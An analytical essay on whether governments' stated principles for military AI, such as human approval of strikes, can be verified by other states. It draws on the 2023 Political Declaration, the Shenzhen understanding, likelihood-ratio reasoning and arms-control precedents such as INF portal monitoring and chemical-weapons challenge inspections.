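# Can a nation's claimed AI values be checked by adversaries and allies?

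## What states say about their AI, and what it means to check it

Governments that use artificial intelligence in their armed forces commonly say that a human stays in charge, that the use is lawful, and that they test it before deploying it. Other governments have to decide how much of this to believe. In the most prominent recent case, in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported that President Trump and President Xi, meeting in Shenzhen, had agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions made with AI. The account published by China's state news agency does not mention military decisions.

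The *claiming state* is the state that says its AI follows a principle, and the *checking state* is the ally or adversary that wants to know whether the claim is true. *Verification* is any process by which one state assesses whether another is keeping a commitment. The definition is deliberately broad and includes factory inspections, satellite photographs and technical tests of software. Arms control offers a long record of such methods. The definition excludes a state's testing of its own systems, from which other governments learn nothing until they see some of the evidence. After Shenzhen, the United States and China are each both a claiming state and a checking state.

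### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent worded the understanding three ways on CNBC the day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" made by "SI" (short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). In the same sentence he ruled out autonomy for "major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

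These are different promises. Choosing one target for one drone is a military decision, but few commanders would call it a major operation. A country that let software pick individual targets within an operation a general had ordered would break the first version and keep the last.

The Chinese account is even vaguer. The only passage on AI in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is a remark by Xi that the two countries should work together against the technology's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's own call, not as an agreement between the two leaders, and the report does not mention weapons or military decisions.

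Two months earlier, by contrast, after Xi's September visit to Washington, China published a numbered list of outcomes that included a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House announced the same channel, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments can therefore publish matching accounts of an AI agreement when both want to.

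It is still quite plausible that the leaders discussed the matter in Shenzhen. In a speech the week before, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

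### The Political Declaration of 2023

The fullest written set of principles for military AI that many states share is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The United States drafted it and unveiled it in The Hague in February 2023, then revised it later that year. It covers every military use of AI, from weapons to payroll. Under its ten measures, states should:

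- A: have their military organizations adopt and implement the principles;
- B: take steps such as legal reviews to keep the use of AI within international law, and consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians;
- C: have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems;
- D: take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias;
- E: see that the relevant personnel exercise appropriate care;
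- F: develop systems with methods, data sources and documentation that their own defense personnel can understand and audit;
- G: train the people who use or approve these systems, partly to counter automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily;
- H: give each system explicit, well-defined uses;
- I: test systems rigorously over their whole life, and monitor those that keep learning so that critical safety features do not degrade;
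- J: build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

None of this is legally binding. In a commentary also titled *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that the declaration neither adds to nor alters a state's legal obligations. Their reading carries some authority because Steene was a Pentagon policy adviser who had worked on the declaration.

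The Declaration also creates no procedure for outside checking. Measure F, which mentions transparency and audits, comes closest, but Steene and Jenks explain that its drafters did not intend to require states to let anyone outside their own defense establishments audit anything. The only outward-facing duty is to make the commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how the state is carrying it out. Each state judges for itself what is appropriate. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures, where it qualifies legal steps, oversight, care, users' judgments, testing and safeguards.

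There is a reasonable case for this flexible wording. Steene and Jenks argue that testing should grow stricter as the consequences of failure grow, and a single fixed standard for payroll software and missiles would make little sense. The Declaration's supporters also wanted to spread good practice among states that had no policy at all. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, praised the Declaration as the most comprehensive multilateral measure of its type, but listed "a way to measure global progress" among the things it needed. Still, the flexible wording makes it hard for other states to check compliance, because a government accused of too little testing can always reply that the amount was appropriate.

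Support grew quickly at first. Steene and Jenks give 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023. The total reached 47 later that month, according to a Defense Department article on Joint Base San Antonio's website. Kahn counted 49 in January 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that there were 54 by March, and that the State Department hosted participants from 60 countries at a meeting where the endorsing states planned three working groups. The current number is uncertain.

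China was not among the 2023 endorsers, although some websites list it as one. That November, Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post called the country "notably absent". Analysts told the paper that Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options.

The present US position is hard to determine. In June 2026 Trump signed a new memorandum on AI in national security, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) about it does not mention the Declaration. The memorandum overlaps with the Declaration in requiring that AI systems in the field be "robust, steerable, controllable" and in holding commanders accountable through the chain of command. It also orders a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Steene and Jenks had used the senior-level reviews in the existing directive as their example of measure C in practice, so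 a government that wants to know how Washington now carries out measure C would have to study the replacement. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, February 2026) refers to training and support work "previously done" under the Declaration, which suggests that the effort has at least slowed, though this does not amount to a US withdrawal.

The first version of the Declaration had a provision on nuclear weapons decisions, but the revised version does not. Kahn urged the nuclear powers to make a separate commitment. Ten months later, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reported. This promise is narrower than the Shenzhen one and much less ambiguous. It was also backed by a US rule, since a Biden memorandum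 from the previous month barred the use of AI to get around nuclear launch procedures. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded and replaced Biden's. The White House fact sheet does not mention nuclear weapons, so a reader in Beijing could not tell from it whether the rule survives.

### The REAIM summits

A second group of texts comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in 2023. Each summit has ended with a nonbinding document that governments may endorse. Horowitz and Kahn report that about sixty countries supported the 2023 "Call to Action" and about sixty supported the 2024 "Blueprint for Action". They describe the contents as common-sense commitments, such as that armed forces should use AI in ways that comply with the laws of war.

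The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and its document, "Pathways to Action", drew much less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign, and both sent smaller delegations than in 2024.

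Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that delegates attributed the lower number of signatures to strained relations between the United States and Europe, which had made some governments wary of signing anything jointly. The drop is therefore not good evidence that armed forces had grown more careless. Whether a country signs such a document may reflect its alliances as much as its weapons.

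### China's stated principles

China has also stated principles, mostly in speeches. The most complete short statement is from Zhang Jun, then its ambassador to the United Nations, in a 2023 briefing to the Security Council. MIRI, an American AI safety institute, quotes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements. Zhang called on the international community to prevent risks "beyond human control", ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", and strengthen the evaluation of AI over its whole life cycle. Together, the speech, the Lima understanding and Xi's remark in Shenzhen show a fairly consistent position over three years.

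Taken at face value, Zhang's words on killing go further than anything in the Political Declaration. States that endorse its ten measures do not promise that a person will decide on each attack. They could field a weapon that chooses its own targets if they had reviewed its legality, tested it, trained the crew and kept a way to switch it off. However, Zhang was describing what the world should ensure, and did not announce a rule for China's own forces.

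States also disagree about what counts as a "lethal autonomous weapon system". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes this dispute in a group of government experts that has met for years in Geneva. China, Israel, Russia and the United States all insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most other states wanted to delete it, and some warned that keeping it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. If the term covers only weapons that kill people, a system that finds and destroys radar stations by itself might fall outside a ban on them.

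### What counts as human control

Nearly every statement so far concerns the role of humans, and governments disagree about what that role is. The Geneva group has reached consensus that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The consensus does not specify what a person must do to exercise that responsibility. Some states hold that the laws of war require "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues take to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Others say that the human involvement required depends on the circumstances.

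In 2025 most of the group came to accept a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan argued that existing law already implicitly requires such control. The United States called it useful guidance but not a legal requirement. India and Israel had reservations, including about whether the phrase would mean control at every stage, from design through deployment to use.

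*Human control* here means a person's informed ability to decide on, or stop, an action that an AI system proposes or carries out. This working definition does not depend on settling the legal dispute. It covers both an officer who approves each strike beforehand and a supervisor who watches a system work and can halt it. Because the ability must be informed, the definition excludes an operator who approves every recommendation within seconds and has no means of judging any of them.

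Bessent's word, "involved", sets a lower standard. The Political Declaration describes autonomy as a system operating without further human intervention after activation, so even a fully autonomous weapon involves the human who activates it.

### When evidence changes anything

Suppose that a claim is clear enough to check and that some evidence for it arrives. How much should the checking state change its mind? Probability theory answers with the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

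likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

The checking state multiplies the odds it gave the claim beforehand by this ratio, and the result is the odds it should give afterwards.

Suppose a checking state thinks it as likely as not that a rival keeps humans in control of its armed drones, so the odds are 1 to 1. The rival then publishes a statement of principles. If 95 in 100 honest states would publish one, and 95 in 100 dishonest states would too, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1, however eloquent and detailed the statement is.

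Now suppose the rival lets foreign engineers examine the drones' control software, and that 60 in 100 honest states would allow this but only 15 in 100 dishonest ones would. (All these numbers are invented.) The ratio is 4, so a checking state that began at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80 percent confidence that the rival is honest. A more suspicious state that began at 20 percent should rise only to 50. A refusal would be weaker evidence, because honest states have military secrets too. Since 40 in 100 honest states would refuse and 85 in 100 dishonest ones would, the ratio is a little under one half, and the state that began at even odds should fall to about 32 percent.

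The ratio also depends on which claim the evidence is supposed to support. Bessent's interview is fair evidence that the leaders reached some understanding in Shenzhen, because Beijing could have embarrassed him by denying it. Xinhua's report is slight evidence against that, because a Chinese government that had accepted no limit on its armed forces would have been at least as likely to publish that general sentence about human control as one that had accepted a limit. For the separate claim that either country's forces will keep humans in control, both accounts have a ratio close to 1, because Bessent and Xinhua could have used the same words even if neither military had planned to change anything.

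## From a stated value to a claim that can be checked

A government that says humans control its military AI could be making any of four kinds of claim. An *intention claim* is about what the government means to do, such as never letting a machine decide whom to kill. A *procedure claim* is about rules and institutions, such as a standing order that requires an officer to approve every target. A *system claim* is about what a machine can do, such as a drone being unable to fire until it receives an approval signal. A *conduct claim* is about what people and machines did in a given case, such as an officer approving last Tuesday's strike before the drone fired.

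Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Soldiers can ignore a standing order, and a technician can disable an approval lock. An army might have approved every strike so far even though no order required it. Proving one claim therefore gives only partial evidence for the others.

The claims also call for different evidence. An outsider would check a procedure by reading orders and interviewing staff, while engineers would check a system by testing it or studying its code. An intention can't be inspected directly. The Chinese scholar Dong Ting (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, points out that mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether code written by an AI model behaves as claimed. For conduct, Dong suggests tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what actions it took, so that any later alteration can be detected.

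Proposals for regulating AI mostly address systems and conduct rather than intentions. *AI Verification*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mentions design standards, bans on applications such as lethal autonomous weapons, and limits on the decisions AI can make, such as whether to use force. A state makes a system claim when it accepts a design standard, and mostly conduct claims when it accepts a ban or a limit on decisions.

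### Sorting the Political Declaration's measures

Most of the ten measures in the Political Declaration of 2023, the nonbinding text that the United States drafted, concern procedures.

| Kind of claim | Example | What a checker would examine | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | "We will never let a machine decide whom to kill" | Nothing directly | Parts of B and D |
| Procedure | A standing order requires approval of each target | Orders, training courses, review boards, staff | A, B, C, D, F, G, I |
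| System | The drone cannot fire without an approval signal | Hardware, software, test results | H, J, part of I |
| Conduct | An officer approved last Tuesday's strike | Records, witnesses, physical traces | E |

The sorting is rough. Measure D, on minimizing "unintended bias", looks like a procedure, but whether a bias counts depends on what the state intended. Steene and Jenks give the example of software that screens personnel for promotion and is designed to favor a field such as air defense. An auditor who found that bias could not tell from the software alone whether the state had fallen short of measure D. Measure B is partly similar, since it calls on states to "consider" how AI could help protect civilians, and a state can consider this without acting.

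Only measure E deals mainly with what people do on a particular occasion, and its standard is "appropriate care". Measure C has senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, but Steene and Jenks note that it applies to development and deployment and leaves out use, so it does not cover particular strikes. None of the ten measures requires a state to record who approved an attack.

Measure F, the one that mentions audits, calls only for a state's own "relevant defense personnel" to be able to examine the methods, data and documentation behind a system. For American systems, that means Americans in the defense establishment.

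A test from domestic regulation shows another gap in measure F. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, counts a provision as one on evaluation or verification only if it directs an identified actor to measure or check something specific. A duty to hold an annual audit fails this test if it does not specify what the auditor examines. Measure F identifies both the people and the material, but it does not direct anybody to carry out an audit, so a defense ministry could comply by keeping documentation that nobody checks. Measure I does better because it requires testing for safety, security and effectiveness, but it gives other governments no right to see the results.

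### A rule on human involvement

As Bessent describes it, the Shenzhen understanding is that humans should take part in major military actions. This is a harder case because it could be a claim of any of the four kinds. To make it a conduct claim that an observer could test, the two governments would have to agree on which actions are major, who the human is, what taking part requires and when it must happen.

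The word "major" has the same weakness as "appropriate" in the Political Declaration, since each state would decide for itself which of its actions were major. A numerical threshold would be easier to apply, but a state could evade it. If the rule covered strikes with more than fifty weapons, a state could launch fifty at a time. Defining the actions by their targets seems better, because the other side can often see what was attacked. The rule could cover attacks on people and attacks on anything in another state's territory, including an unstaffed radar station.

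If the rule covered only targets that AI selected, a state could avoid it by claiming that an analyst chose the target, and no one looking at the bomb crater could tell whether that was true. A rule that covers every missile, bomb and armed drone removes that excuse. It would also cover many strikes that involve no AI, but a person normally orders those anyway, so the extra burden is probably modest.

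The human should be an officer who has the authority to refuse and holds a post that the state has listed in advance. This excludes the programmer who wrote the targeting software and the technician who switched it on. Involvement should mean that the officer sees the relevant information, has time to consider it and then takes a positive step to approve the attack, so that silence never counts as approval. The approval should come after a person or system has picked the particular target, and should expire if the attack does not follow soon.

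The resulting rule might read:

> No missile, bomb or armed drone may attack people, including the crew of a vehicle or aircraft, or anything on or above another state's territory, unless an officer in a listed post has approved that particular target in the previous twelve hours. The officer must have the authority to refuse, and must have had the target's identity, the evidence for it and the expected civilian harm on screen for at least five minutes before approving it.

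The five minutes and twelve hours are placeholders that negotiators would argue over. Still, every clause now raises a question with a yes-or-no answer.

The rule is still hard to check in one respect, because it makes a negative claim, that no strike happened without approval. A state can produce a hundred proper approvals without showing that there was no unapproved hundred-and-first strike. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats this asymmetric burden of proof as a separate challenge. The problem is slightly smaller for the choice of targets, because a state whose territory is attacked can count many of the hits itself and ask for the approval for each one.

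### Two hard cases

Suppose an operator approves a hundred machine-proposed targets in an hour. That leaves 36 seconds for each. The operator is certainly "involved", so Bessent's wording permits it. The draft rule allows at most twelve approvals an hour if the officer considers targets one after another, so at least 88 of the hundred would break it. To keep up the pace lawfully, the commander would need nine officers. (An operator who put all hundred targets on one screen for five minutes would technically comply, so the final text should require the five minutes to run separately for each target.)

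This is an improvement, but time is only a proxy for judgment. Nine officers could each wait five minutes and still agree with the machine "reflexively or thoughtlessly", which Steene and Jenks warn against. Supervisors could better test whether approval is informed by slipping known false targets into the queue and counting how many the officers reject.

The time limit would also forbid some conduct that nobody should object to. If the hundred targets are tanks in a single column on an open road, a careful officer does not need more than eight hours to approve them. The drafters could let an officer approve a group of targets at once, but they would then have to define "group" tightly, or a state could treat every building on a city-wide target list as one group.

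Missile defense raises the opposite problem. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 15 kilometers away, flying at 300 meters per second. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds, so a rule that required five minutes of thought would in effect forbid the ship to defend itself. Bessent's broadest wording, "any military decisions", seems to have this result. The two governments could avoid it by agreeing that the sailor who switched on the defenses was "involved", but then any autonomous weapon would meet the requirement.

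The draft rule avoids this by its choice of targets. An incoming missile carries no people, and over the open sea it is not above another state's territory, so the ship may fire automatically. But if the ship's computer mistakes an airliner for a missile and shoots it down, the state has attacked people without approval and has broken the rule. That seems to me to create the right incentives, but some navies would refuse to sign a rule they could break through an honest radar error.

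They might accept a separate rule for defensive systems. An officer would switch on the automatic mode for a stated area and number of hours, the system would fire only at objects above a certain speed, and a trained person would watch with the means to stop it. The speed threshold is a system claim, which engineers could test on the equipment. The watcher has human control, meaning an informed ability to stop the action, only if a person can tell an airliner from a missile in well under 50 seconds.

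A claim can be worded precisely and still lack the evidence needed to check it. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today, and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They consider rules on computations in data centers unverifiable today but verifiable after the same five years of effort.

### The Safe AI Forum paper

The most recent work on turning stated values into checkable claims concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by American, Chinese and other authors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts with lessons from past cooperation, then examines how the goals of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims". It then covers verification methods,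 grouped as oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based.

A claim has to be defined before a method is chosen to check it, because a method can only confirm or refute a definite statement. For example, the hypothetical goal "developers should not release dangerous models" states an intention and leaves "dangerous" undefined. A checkable claim might be that a named company ran an agreed set of tests on a particular model before its release date, and that the model scored below an agreed limit. An inspector could establish that this claim was false, but not that the model was safe, since the tests might be poor. The checkable claim therefore leaves out some of the original goal.

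Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also begin with policy goals, taking three as examples and asking what could verify each. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and contact with the authorities and companies concerned. Their paper covers shared safety commitments, and a government could not simply apply the same approach to weapons, where secrecy is greater.

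### Whether anyone can check a value

All of this replaces a value with something else: a rule, a test score, an approval. A skeptic could object that the value itself has escaped. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Checks reach only conduct and artifacts, meaning what people do and what they make, such as weapons, orders and records.
2. The same conduct and artifacts fit different values.
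3. Therefore no check reaches values.

Two hypothetical states, Northland and Southland, have the same drones, the same orders requiring an officer to approve each target, and the same ten-year record of approved strikes. Northland's leaders intend to keep the rule whatever happens, but Southland's plan to drop human approval on the first day of a major war because they expect the faster side to win. Inspectors who visited both countries in peacetime would report the same findings, and those findings would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 on the question of which state is sincere.

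The example shows that the same conduct can fit different values, so the second premise is true in that sense. But this means only that no amount of conduct proves a value beyond doubt. To conclude that checks tell us nothing about values, the skeptic needs a much stronger premise, that any given conduct is *equally likely* whatever a state's values are. That is false in most cases. A state that despises the rule is more likely than Northland to skip approval when it is inconvenient, and to be caught doing so.

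The example also generously assumes that the two states look identical. If Southland's armed forces are to fight without human approval from the first day, someone has to write the software mode, train the crews and tell the commanders, all of which leaves artifacts and conduct that Northland would lack. For the two states to look identical, the plan must exist only in a few leaders' heads, and then the forces may not be able to carry it out well. An outside government might also discover the plan without any inspection. Harack and colleagues count intelligence operations and satellite imagery among the techniques that work without the other state's cooperation.

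One reply to the skeptic accepts the argument but denies that it matters, because agreements depend on conduct, not motive. Scher and Thiergart describe verification mechanisms as giving one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. That description doesn't require the parties to know each other's reasons. Two governments could both comply with a rule that keeps officers in charge of drones, one because it fears killing civilians and the other because it fears its own generals. On this view, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) sets too strict a condition by stating that effective oversight of military AI requires "shared values" as well as precise definitions of capabilities.

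I think this reply fully works for claims about the past and present. It works much less well for a promise about wartime, because the conduct hasn't happened yet and the inspectors may have to leave the day war begins. The checking state has to predict what Southland will do, and knowing Southland's motives would improve that prediction. The parties can reduce the problem by regulating preparations. If the agreement bans any software mode that skips approval, and any exercise that practices fighting that way, Southland must either break the rule in peacetime or start the war unprepared to fight without approval. This protection lasts only as long as Southland would need to write the software and train the crews, which might not be long.

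The other reply is that conduct does reveal motive when a state has repeatedly been tempted to behave differently. On a quiet day, requiring human approval is almost no burden, so sincere and insincere states both do it, and a thousand such days are no better evidence of motive than one. A state's conduct is more informative when an enemy jams the radio links in a border clash and a commander must either lose the drones or let them attack on their own.

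Suppose a sincere state keeps human approval in 95 of 100 such episodes and an insincere one in 70 of 100. (These numbers are invented too.) Each episode in which the state keeps the rule has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 70, or about 1.36. If the episodes are independent, ten in a row have a combined ratio of 1.36 to the tenth power, or about 21. A checking state that started at even odds should then be about 95 percent confident that the other is sincere.

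Southland defeats this calculation, because its leaders plan to behave well in every border clash and save their violation for the major war. Suppose that one insincere state in ten is like Southland, and acts exactly as a sincere state would until then. After *n* episodes in which the state has kept the rule, the ratio is

0.95ⁿ ÷ (0.1 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.70ⁿ)

For ten episodes this comes to about 7 instead of 21. As *n* grows, the term for the ordinary cheats becomes negligible compared with the others, and the ratio approaches 10 but never passes it. A checking state that began at even odds can therefore never become more than about 91 percent confident by watching border clashes, however many there are. To be more confident, it needs evidence about the plan itself, such as a defector's testimony or signs that crews are practicing without the approval step.

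## Verification in arms control and its cost in secrecy

Arms control negotiators have spent decades devising checks between governments that distrust each other. They usually begin by replacing a promise with something a person or machine can count, such as missile silos, railcars above a certain length or tonnes of a named chemical. These counts often leave out what the inspected state most wants to keep secret.

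### Watching from outside

Treaties use the term *national technical means* for the satellites, radars and radio receivers that one state uses to observe another from outside its territory. The first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, agreed in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in 1972, relied entirely on them for verification. The agreement froze the number of launchers, because satellites can photograph a missile silo during the months it takes to build. Satellites could not show how many warheads the missile inside carried, and over the following years both countries replaced many single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried several.

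States can make this kind of watching easier. In SALT I, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. The START treaty of 1991 largely banned encryption of the measurements that missiles radio to the ground during test flights. The cooperative measures in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 included opening the roofs of shelters for mobile missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

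### Inventories and inspectors

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Many of these missiles traveled on trucks and could move at night, so satellites alone were not enough to verify the ban. Each country therefore gave the other an inventory, and inspectors checked it 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The two sides then blew up, burned or cut apart 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

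It was harder to check that nobody was building new banned missiles. A plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, which was legal and looked much like it. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gates day and night, but could not go inside. They weighed and measured any departing railcar big enough to hold an SS-20, and used an imaging machine to find the length and diameter of the missile in its canister. The check depended on a 20-centimeter difference in the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on an SS-20 and 3.07 meters on an SS-25. Eight times a year the inspectors could also pick a canister at random and have it opened. Soviet inspectors watched a rocket motor plant in Utah under similar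 rules.

The Americans thus counted banned missiles leaving one factory and learned little about how the Soviet Union made the legal ones. Inspectors also had a detector that distinguished the two types of missile by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* presents this detector as a model of creative verification.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Twice a year each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, and each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front section after putting covers over the warheads. The inspectors could count the covered objects but not study their shape. Warheads in storage did not count toward the limit, and a bomber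 counted as one warhead however many it could carry.

### Managed access

Ordinary chemical plants use many of the same ingredients and much of the same equipment as weapons plants. Partly for this reason, governments took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Harack and colleagues note that governments agreed only after solving the problem of verification. Members declare their weapons and the plants that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, an independent body in The Hague, then measure the weapons stocks and compare the plants with the declarations.

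A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The host has no right to refuse, but it can negotiate *managed access*, meaning limits on what the inspectors see. The treaty's verification annex lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It can also restrict sample analysis to testing for listed chemicals, so that the inspectors learn that a vat contains no nerve agent without learning what it does contain. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

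In principle, this is the most attractive precedent for military software, because it lets a foreigner into a secret site to answer one question. But states have little experience of using it under pressure, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

### How many inspections are enough

Inspectors can rarely look at everything, so they take a random sample. Suppose that a share *f* of the items breaks the rule. The chance that one randomly chosen item is clean is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore

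1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the items break the rule, inspectors need to check 59 to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation. If only 1 percent do, they need to check 299. In general, they need to check about 3 ÷ *f* items, where *f* is the fraction that break the rule, so a cheat who breaks it a tenth as often forces the other side to inspect ten times as many items.

If one canister in twenty at Votkinsk had held an SS-20 undetected by the imaging machine, eight random openings a year would have had only a 34 percent chance of catching at least one. If one canister in five had held an SS-20, the chance would have been 83 percent. The openings were thus a poor check on small numbers of illegal missiles but a fairly good one on a serious production program, which was the greater military danger.

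An honest state will pass all 59 inspections, assuming inspectors raise no false alarms, while a state that cheats on 5 percent of its items will pass them all about 4.9 percent of the time. Passing is therefore about 21 times as likely if the state is honest. This likelihood ratio is enough to move an inspecting state from even odds to 95 percent confidence that the other is not cheating on that scale.

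All this assumes that the items can be counted, that the inspectors draw from a complete list, and that the stock is large. If a state has 100 missiles and one is illegal, the inspectors need to examine 95 different missiles, not 299, for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every violation they see. If they recognize only a share *d*, the chance of catching one falls to 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. With *f* at 5 percent, they need 119 inspections instead of 59 if *d* is one half, and no number of inspections is enough if *d* is zero.

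### Proving that something is absent

Inspectors who sample from a state's list cannot select an item the state left off it. A state with 1,000 legal missiles in declared bases and 50 illegal ones in an undeclared cave will pass every random inspection of the bases. It would also pass if it had no illegal missiles, so the clean results are no evidence about whether the cave exists.

The rule that no strike happens without approval is hard to check for the same reason, because confirming that something is absent means checking everywhere it might be. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one.

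Harack and colleagues describe how verifiers cope with this by building the process around declarations, which make definite statements about a limited number of objects and sites. Verifiers look separately for omissions and inconsistencies, such as a guarded railway line, photographed by satellite, that leads to a mountain with no declared base. They also track scarce inputs. If an inspector can trace 98 percent of a country's enriched uranium to declared uses, any secret program is limited to the other 2 percent, unless the country also has a secret enrichment plant.

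With enough access, inspectors can come close to proving that a weapons program does not exist. Coe and Vaynman make this argument about Iraq in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs by 1996 but could not convince the United States that it had. They argue that inspectors could in principle have watched every suspicious site continuously, at a small fraction of the cost of the 2003 war. After the invasion, an American-led team did establish that the weapons were gone. On their account, Saddam Hussein prevented this before the war by refusing such access, even though he had no weapons to hide.

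### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman's explanation is the *transparency-security trade-off*: openness that proves compliance can also expose military secrets. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state will keep to an arms limit only if the other side would be likely enough to detect a violation.
2. A state can safely accept monitoring only if the other side would not gain more by exploiting what it learns, through an attack or an arms buildup, than by keeping the deal.
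3. Monitoring that makes detection more likely also reveals more that the other side could exploit.
4. Therefore, when outside observation is inadequate and the least monitoring that would deter cheating is more than the most that would be safe, the two states cannot make a deal.

They state the requirement for detection mathematically. Slightly simplified in notation, a deal can deter secret cheating only if

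δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

τ is the chance that monitoring reveals a secret weapons program in a given period, and λ is the chance that the program succeeds in that period. *S* is what the two states together save by having the deal, *G* is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, *k* is the cost of the program, and δ is the weight states give to the next period. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the benefit the cheating state can expect to lose, either because the other state detects the program or because it succeeds and the new weapons become known. The more decisive the weapon, the larger *G* is, and the better the monitoring has to be.

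Coe and Vaynman's argument depends mostly on the premise that monitoring leaks exploitable information. They show that without this premise, a deal would always be possible in their model, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state that lost nothing by being watched could agree to as much monitoring as the other side wanted.

Their historical cases mostly support this. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies and journalists could see them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run low and it did not want France to find out, and one British minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard."

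Iraq is the clearest case of the conflict between verification and secrecy. Saddam's presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to enter them. But he also lived there, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The office that had concealed the weapons programs also ran his bodyguard. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters.

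Senior American officials took Saddam's obstruction as evidence that he had weapons. They gave too little weight to how he would have behaved without them. If nearly any ruler in his position would have kept inspectors out of the palaces, with or without weapons, the refusal had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was therefore very weak evidence.

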